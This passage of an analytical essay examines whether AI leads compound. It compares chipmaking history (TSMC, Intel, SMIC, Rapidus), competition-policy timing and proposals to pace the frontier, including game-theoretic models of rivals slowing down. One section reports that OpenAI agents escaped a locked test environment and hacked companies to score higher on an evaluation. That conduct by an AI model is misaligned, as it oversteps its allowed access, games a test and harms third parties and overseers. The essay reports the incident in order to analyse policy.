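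Default placement could matter as much for chatbots as it did for search. Motorola has agreed to install the AI search company Perplexity's app on new phones, and Google has distribution agreements for Gemini with Samsung and others. But business customers can run their own tasks on several models and compare the results, whereas Google's users rarely compared its results with Bing's. People who use whatever assistant comes with their phone are probably more likely than businesses to overlook a challenger.

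Chatbots also learn about individual users. A chatbot that remembers a person's projects and preferences becomes harder for that person to leave, much like the thermostat. These memories give the leader no advantage with people who have never used a chatbot, and users who can export them to a rival could take most of the benefit with them.

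## Chipmaking, where each generation costs more to enter

Microsoft built a search engine nearly as good as Google's on desktop computers, but few people switched to it. A chipmaker with better chips would find eager customers, but hardly any company can make them. The industry names each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. In 2001, 18 companies could make the leading generation, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Wars Begin* (2021). In late 2026, three can: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

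### Fewer companies, more expensive factories

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) reports that the cost of a leading factory rose 11% a year over 25 years, and that the next generation's factory cost about $7 billion in 2017. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* gives newer estimates from the consulting firm IBS for a factory that processes 50,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month.

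| Generation | Period | Companies making it | Cost of a leading factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 18 | About $1.3 billion |
| 16/14 nm | 2014–16 | 4 | $5–6 billion |
| 7 nm | From 2018 | 3 | About $7 billion |
| 3 nm | From 2022 | 3 | About $20 billion |
| 2 nm | From 2025 | 3 | About $28 billion |

The first two costs are calculated by assuming steady growth of 11% a year up to 2017, not estimated directly. The others may describe factories of different sizes, and location and design choices can change the total significantly, according to BCG's *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs*. The names of the generations are also imprecise. Intel's 2-nanometre-class process performs about as well as TSMC's 3-nanometre ones, according to Troadec, in *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry*.

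Including process development, the cost of building a leading factory rose by 13% a year while the chip market grew by only 5%. At those rates, the number of equally large companies that the market can support halves about every nine and a half years. The actual decline was faster. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies with a leading factory in 2002–03 and four by about 2015. The survivors could pay for the next factory partly because they took over the business of companies that had given up. If these trends had continued, the market would have had room for only one manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032, which Thompson and Spanuth took as a sign that the trends could not last. Demand for AI chips has since made the market grow faster.

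GlobalFoundries and UMC stopped developing 7-nanometre processes in 2018 because the return looked doubtful. Both had customers and engineers, and their factories were only one generation old. Catching up became impractical for them when the next step cost more than they could expect to earn from it, even though they were still close to the leaders.

### How practice lowers costs

A new process at first produces mostly scrap. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that the yield, the share of chips that work, can start at 10% and end above 90%. If a processed wafer costs $5,000 and holds 100 chips, each working chip costs $500 at a 10% yield and $56 at a 90% yield. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) shows that yields rise because engineers deliberately work to improve them,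 not automatically with production, and that some of what they learn is useful only in the plant where they learned it.

Irwin and Klenow measured this learning in seven generations of memory chips, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. Each time a company's cumulative experience doubled, its cost per chip fell by about 20%. A rival's chip added about 0.3 times as much to that experience as one of the company's own, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Because the rest of the world usually produced over three times as much as any one company, rivals' production contributed more in total to a company's experience than its own did.

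In a simple example, a chip costs $100 once a company has the experience of making a million, and 20% less each time that experience doubles. The challenger has made one million chips, and the leader has made either 8 million or 64 million. With spillovers, each company also gains 0.3 chips' worth of experience from every chip the other makes.

| Leader's past output | Leader's cost | Challenger's cost, no spillovers | Challenger's cost, with spillovers |
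|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | $51 | $100 | $67 |
| 64 million | $26 | $100 | $38 |

Spillovers always give a challenger at least 0.3 times the leader's experience, so its costs are never more than 47% higher than the leader's. Without spillovers, the cost gap has no upper limit.

The gap also shrinks if the challenger can sell as many chips as the leader. Suppose the leader has made 8 million chips and both companies then make another 8 million. Even without spillovers, the leader's cost per chip falls to $41 and the challenger's to $49. But the challenger has to survive its losses until then. If chips sell for $60, it loses $40 on its next chip without spillovers and $7 with them.

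Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, asked when the leader is more likely than the challenger to win the next sale. In their model, two companies set prices for buyers who arrive one after another and have different preferences. The leader always has the better chance if both companies care very little about future profits, or nearly as much about them as about present ones. When companies care only about present profits, the leader charges less because its costs are lower. Between these extremes, the leader may lose its advantage, because a challenger that still has a lot to learn has a reason to accept a loss on a sale and a leader that has finished learning does not.

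A challenger may also leave the market. Cabral and Riordan show that learning can lead to predatory pricing, in which low prices help drive a rival out, if companies have fixed costs they can avoid by leaving. The next generation's factory is such a cost, because a company can still decide not to build it.

A company's lead in experience lasts longer if that experience is useful for the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over substantially in only two of seven cases. When memory chips moved from 16K to 64K, seven new companies entered and five left, which suggests that a newcomer could start almost level with established companies. But *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that experience carried over widely in another type of memory chip.

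Newer data also suggest that experience with one generation of chips carries over to the next. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied factories that made chips for other companies between 2004 and 2019. They estimate a learning rate of about 22%, with large spillovers across borders and between generations. Their data identify the country but not the individual factory, so they treat each country as one company. Even so, a newcomer to today's processors probably can't count on its competitors starting from scratch with each generation.

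### How TSMC passed Intel

TSMC began with borrowed technology and public money. Taiwan's government ran a pilot plant with the American company RCA, took on the early financial risk, and in 1987 created TSMC as a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies have designed. Most chip companies at the time designed and made their own chips, and they dismissed the foundries for having less advanced manufacturing processes. In 2011 Intel introduced a new type of transistor, the finFET, three years before any foundry did.

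Outside customers gave TSMC a way to catch up. As factories became more expensive, many chip companies closed theirs or stopped building new ones, and turned to foundries such as TSMC. TSMC could fill a factory with orders from many companies, while Intel's production depended mostly on sales of its own processors. TSMC also worked closely with customers and equipment suppliers to solve production problems, which Goldberg and colleagues think is one way knowledge spreads between companies.

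TSMC still needed a delay at Intel to get ahead. Intel introduced its 10-nanometre process in 2016 but didn't ship chips made with it until 2019, more than two years late. TSMC shipped its comparable 7-nanometre process in 2018, 31 years after its founding. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories over about a decade, so a lack of money does not explain its delay. One analyst blamed Intel's attempt to design a single process for both its own processors and outside customers.

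New machines from the Dutch company ASML then helped TSMC stay ahead. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193, so they can print finer patterns in one step. *The Fab visualizations* puts the list price of an early machine at around $180 million and names Intel, Samsung and TSMC as funders of the research. Intel nevertheless limited its use of EUV in its next process and tried to print many of the finest features in several steps with the older light. This caused alignment errors, defects and another delay. By 2021 TSMC and Samsung had two or three years of experience with EUV.

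TSMC didn't have to invent these machines, but buying them was not enough to succeed. Samsung had them too. Patel and Koch reported in *Clash of the Foundries* (October 2024) that Samsung's yields had been poor since its 7-nanometre generation, and that TSMC made every noteworthy leading-edge processor, including Intel's. As rootnodes points out in *The Geography of Compute*, AMD and Nvidia could therefore pass Intel in important markets without owning a leading factory.

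Intel is now the challenger. When it returned to the foundry business in 2021, the analyst Robert Maire said that "TSMC almost has to slip up for Intel to catch them." TSMC planned to invest $100 billion over the following three years, an example of the reinvestment moat in RAND's model. Intel still began 2-nanometre-class production in November 2025, a month before TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. But Intel started on development lines, while TSMC started at two high-volume factories.

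### SMIC without the newest machines

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has plenty of potential customers but no EUV machines. The United States requires suppliers to get special licences before selling SMIC advanced equipment. In April 2021 Semiconductor Engineering reported that this requirement had stalled SMIC's work on a 7-nanometre process, three years after TSMC had shipped 7-nanometre chips. SMIC later made such chips by using older machines to print fine patterns in several steps. Intel had run into trouble with the same approach, because each additional step can cause misalignment and defects.

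Reliable figures on SMIC's progress are scarce. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a machine-written wiki, puts SMIC at 7 nanometres, one to two generations behind TSMC, with yields of 20–50% on chips for Huawei. At those yields, each working chip costs 1.6 to 4 times as much as it would at an 80% yield, assuming a wafer costs the same to process. The gap may be wider than the wiki estimates, because TSMC has followed its first 7-nanometre process with 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre ones. SMIC's best process may still be at the 7-nanometre level in late 2026, in which case TSMC reached that level eight years earlier.

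Export controls have also helped SMIC in one respect. Huawei lost access to TSMC and had to develop its Ascend AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In an open market, Huawei would probably have bought better chips from TSMC. Instead, its orders give Chinese manufacturers the practice they need to raise their yields and the income to continue. In Cabral and Riordan's terms, the controls take some of the next sales away from the leader.

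China's position is much stronger in older chips. It has about 21% of the world's foundry capacity, mostly for mature processes, and Troadec thinks this could reach 30% by 2031. Experience with mature processes is of limited use for advanced ones as long as China can neither buy the machines its rivals use nor build its own.

### Rapidus's leap to 2 nanometres

Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10% in 2019, according to 吳 (2026), in *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光*. Japan had long since fallen behind in advanced processors, and Rapidus, a government-backed start-up, is trying to go straight to 2 nanometres. It can buy EUV machines, and it bought the know-how for its process from IBM, which develops chip technology but does not manufacture chips (HardverFokusz.hu, *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás*, 2026).

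The state has paid for nearly all of this. Its total support reached ¥2.6 trillion, or about $16 billion, in June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Rapidus has also raised ¥425 billion by selling shares, including some to the state, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). About ¥2.35 trillion of the state's money was for research and development. If the rest went into shares, other investors have contributed only about ¥180 billion, or $1.1 billion. The state's $16 billion is less than three fifths of IBS's cost estimate for a full-sized 2-nanometre factory, and Rapidus must also pay to develop its process.

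Rapidus has made quick technical progress. Its pilot line in Hokkaido started in April 2025, and by July 2026 it had working EUV equipment and a 2-nanometre prototype. It also had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). In November the company said it still planned to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028).

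On 3 December, Nikkei Asia reported that this now applies only to standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots. According to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the report, the chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. They need a more complex process design kit, the information a factory gives its customers so they can design chips for its process. Most customers want the AI chips in volume, so the products that would give Rapidus the most practice will come last.

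Even if Rapidus keeps to its schedule, its first 2-nanometre chips will come about two years after TSMC's. Its prototype shows that a newcomer can skip many generations and still make a modern transistor. Rapidus could buy the manufacturing process from IBM, but not experience of using it to make chips in large volumes. Nobody knows yet whether Rapidus can do so at a good yield and a competitive price.

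### What a late AI challenger can obtain

The large leaps in chipmaking depended on purchased machines, licensed knowledge and long-term funding. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan's government negotiated licences for its companies in the 1950s. South Korea's three main chipmakers made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. China also spent heavily for decades but was less successful at persuading foreign companies to share what they knew.

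An AI challenger can buy or rent its equipment if enough chips are available and governments allow it, and much of the knowledge it needs is public. It will have a harder time getting a leader to license its best methods. IBM had no chip factories of its own, so it could sell its process to Rapidus without creating a competitor. Japanese chipmakers did risk creating competitors, and they shared much less with South Korean companies than American chipmakers did. OpenAI and Anthropic would face a similar risk if they licensed their methods.

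AI challengers with a rich owner or a government behind them can get patient funding, but patience is riskier in AI than in chipmaking. A new chip generation takes about two and a half years or longer, so Rapidus could start two years after TSMC and still be less than one generation behind. If AI capability doubles every six months, a laboratory that is two years behind must catch a leader whose system is 16 times as capable as its own.

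The barrier in chipmaking is also a barrier in AI, because nearly all the best AI chips come from TSMC's factories. CNAS (2026) reports that AI companies consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck in their expansion. More money can help a challenger outbid others for chips, but it can't quickly increase the supply, since a new factory takes several years to build (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2026). The shortage also slows the leaders, though their long-term compute contracts partly protect them.

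## When intervention can still change the outcome

Outside intervention can change who leads, or by how much, only during a limited window. Some people who discuss this window want to keep the race open so that a challenger can still overtake the leader. Others want to keep whoever leads under outside control, so that a government or court can stop the leader before its advantage becomes irreversible.

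The chance for a challenger to catch the leader and the chance for intervention to change the outcome can end at different times. By 2024, Bing had little chance of overtaking Google, but a court could still order Google to share its data. The reverse could happen in AI if several laboratories were level but none could control its own systems.

### Measures that help one aim and hurt the other

Helping followers keeps the race open, but it can also make everyone hurry. If governments gave laboratories a few months behind the leader the chips they lack, the leader would have less time to test a model before a rival matched it. Leaders also speed up the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can spread good safety practices more effectively from first place, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the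 Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this makes others race to superintelligence too.

Slowing followers gives the leader more time, which it can spend on safety or on extending its lead. Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", though Willison notes that it denies ever wanting a ban on open-weight models. Losing access to distillation could set followers back by months, but a crackdown alone would not make the leader use that time for safety.

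### Acting early on weak evidence

David Collingridge described this timing problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma is worse if a lead compounds, because the gap grows while people wait for evidence. Sytsma warns that by the time anyone is certain whether a lead is compounding, it may be too late to act. Sytsma's simulations allow a rough estimate of the effect of waiting. With self-improvement, strong denial worked in about 25% of runs if it began early, but in only 11.5% if it began at a fivefold gap. Suppose the policy costs the same either way, and that those who wait find out for certain whether they need it. If there is a 50%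 chance that the lead will compound, acting early is better than waiting as long as the policy costs less than 13.5% of the harm it is meant to prevent. At a 10% chance, the policy must cost less than 1.5% of that harm.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later. A temporary waiting period fits this advice better than breaking up a company.

Politics adds a further delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to greet another tree. He notes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier but now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

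### Competition rules designed to act early

Competition authorities usually have to prove that a company broke the law before they can change its behaviour, which took the US government years in Google's case. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) instead gives the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", duties in advance. The European Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper if it is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (2024) lets the competition regulator set rules for companies with "strategic market status". The regulator must look at least five years ahead when it judges a company's market power.

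Both regimes began with companies that had been dominant for years. Britain's regulator designated Google's search business in October 2025, including the AI-written answers in search results but leaving out the Gemini assistant for the time being. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services, and whether chatbot developers can get its search data. These measures could help a challenger reach users, but they don't help it train a frontier model.

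The European law also shows how hard it is to write rules for a market that doesn't exist yet. Legislators finished it two months before ChatGPT appeared, and its list of regulated services has no separate category for chatbots. More than three years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first binding duties. If a leader's capability doubles every six months, it would double more than six times in that period.

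### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers, who numbered 1,386 by mid-September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Their proposal responds to Collingridge's dilemma by making late action easier without requiring anyone to decide now.

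Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on an evaluation. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

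In November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also set capability thresholds that a model could pass only with matching improvements in safety and security.

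The fifth element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time. A 60-day wait allows at most six rounds of self-improvement a year and a 90-day wait allows four, which rules out the runaway growth in Langley's equation. The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities", because a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

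Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait covers every small improvement from January 2027.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of strong investor pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Lifland expects the wait to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland's model suggests that this delays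 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

Applying the wait to every company near the frontier could help challengers as well as safety. If the wait stretched the leader's capability doubling time from three months to six, the leader would be 1.4 times as capable as a challenger three months behind, instead of twice as capable.

A wait that applied only to American companies would help Chinese ones. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). A two-month delay would use up a sixth to a third of that lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, more than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to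 negotiate an international deal.

They also disagree about how to limit progress. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research, whereas Amodei prefers capability thresholds, since a company could earn the right to continue by making its models safer. Either could narrow the gap, because a threshold stops the leader first while others catch up, and a uniform cap reduces the leader's advantage in experiments.

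### Do these rules protect incumbents?

In September, David Sacks, a White House adviser, asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He later called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but doesn't trust the leading company to design it.

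Challengers' motives attract suspicion too. Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated his own AI company. Axios reports that cynics thought he wanted time to catch up.

The laboratories reply that one company can't solve the problem alone, because its rivals would continue. Amodei adds that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support. To protect small companies, some bills apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups doubt this spares them the cost of compliance.

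An exemption for small companies doesn't help a challenger that is about to take the lead, because the rules begin to apply just as it gets close. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the power to block training as close to a licence to train. Today's leaders reached the frontier without one, so a newcomer that needs a licence bears a cost they never did, which is Stigler's definition of a barrier to entry. The argument that regulation protects incumbents is much less convincing for the waiting period, because the leader has the best model to use and so loses the most by waiting.

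Amodei's plan may not become law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democrats to be more willing to regulate when they take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would still need the president's signature. OpenAI published its own call for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to Parekh, OpenAI's call proposed no waiting period and no government role in enforcement.

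### Sharing the leader's system, or building only one

A different approach is to share what the leader has. Since 2024, the National AI Research Resource pilot has given American researchers access to computers and models, though far below frontier scale. Governments could also require a leader to sell access to its best model on equal terms. Challengers could then use that model in their own research and perhaps distill it, but they would still lack the leader's chips.

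Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) that a single international organisation develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so and share the benefits. This would replace open competition with outside control. If that control failed, no challenger would remain to compete with the consortium, so its members would need to settle how to govern it before it had a system powerful enough to resist them.

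### Why rivals might keep to a slower pace

Two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit is

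e^(α·own capability − β·rival's capability)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's.

"Pacing" means advancing together no faster than safety does. If α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both pace. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points. A firm that slows down alone loses 20 points, because its own progress halves while its rival's continues at the same rate.

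Fudenberg and Koh's main result compares these costs with the risk. If the risk is the same at any distance ahead of safety, the two cutoffs are (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, which here are yearly disaster rates of 0.05 and 0.20:

| Chance of disaster in a year ahead of safety | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | The firms can't sustain pacing |
| 5% to 18% | Either racing or pacing can sustain itself |
| Above 18% | Pacing can sustain itself, but racing at all times can't |

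In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but each races if it expects the other to. An agreement is most useful here because it can change what the firms expect. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it lets the other catch up before they continue together, so the race stays open as well as becoming safer. But the leader does this only if capability is not too far ahead of safety. Otherwise, waiting for safety would take so long, with the risk continuing throughout, that the leader prefers to keep racing.

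Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a lag of *L* months. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1−g)·L months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. With g = 0.5 and a lag of seven months, the time OpenAI took to release GPT-4, the lead is three and a half months. The rival then races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

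The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by cheating. With the values above and a discount rate of 15% a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing still pays:

| Chance of disaster in a year ahead of safety | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.4% | 4 months |
| 5.8% | 8 months |
| 9.5% | 3.3 years |
| 13.9% | 8.1 years |

At the lower risks, a delay like GPT-4's could determine whether an agreement holds. Above the upper cutoff of 18%, pacing is sustainable no matter how long the lag is.

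Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has stopped releasing new frontier models for now. This may prevent misuse, but it also makes Anthropic's progress harder for rivals to observe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy. These evaluators could report on internal models without the company releasing them. But they would have to tell rivals enough to show whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it might help competitors.

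The model probably understates the danger of secrecy. It gives firms a fixed top speed, but a real laboratory could use a hidden AI system to speed up its research and gain far more than half the lag. The model also treats hidden systems as harmless until release, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test.

### Signs that a gap has begun to compound

The most direct sign that a gap is compounding would be that each doubling of the leader's capability takes less time than the last, while challengers' doublings don't speed up as much.

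| Sign | Who could see it in late 2026 | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's doublings keep getting shorter | The laboratory and any evaluators it admits | Months |
| Its unreleased models pull further ahead of its public ones | The same people | Months |
| Challengers fall further behind on private benchmarks | Anyone who runs the tests | Months, minus the release delay |
| The leader's share of compute keeps growing | Chipmakers, cloud companies and, in part, readers of company filings | Possibly years |
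| The leader's income pulls away | The public | Possibly very little |

If self-improvement were strong, the warning would be short. Suppose a laboratory's first doubling after it automates its research takes one month, and observers need to see three doublings to be sure that each takes less time than the last. At an *r* of 1.2, insiders would know after 2.7 months, with 6.5 months left before the equation reaches infinity. At an *r* of 1.4, they would have about three months left. If the public sees each model three months late, outsiders would have 3.5 months left in the first case and about two days in the second. Real progress would depart from the equation before it reached infinity, but a release delay would still shorten outsiders' warning.

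Figures that companies publish about AI's role in their work are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026), but that share can't show whether progress is speeding up, and it can't rise above 100%. The overall rate of progress can also understate how much faster research has become. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI's help doesn't directly give a laboratory more chips, so doubling the overall rate requires much more than twice the research work. If progress grew with the square root of research work, for example, doubling the rate would take four times as much work.

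Tracking compute would give the longest warning because data centres take years to build and companies sign contracts for them in advance. But a growing share of compute shows only that a leader could pull away, and a leader could also pull away through better software without its share growing. To detect both kinds of lead, a government would need information about chips and regular reports from evaluators inside the laboratories. It would also need to have the legal power to intervene before the signs appeared, since a few months is too short to pass a law like the Digital Markets Act but long enough to extend a waiting period already in force.
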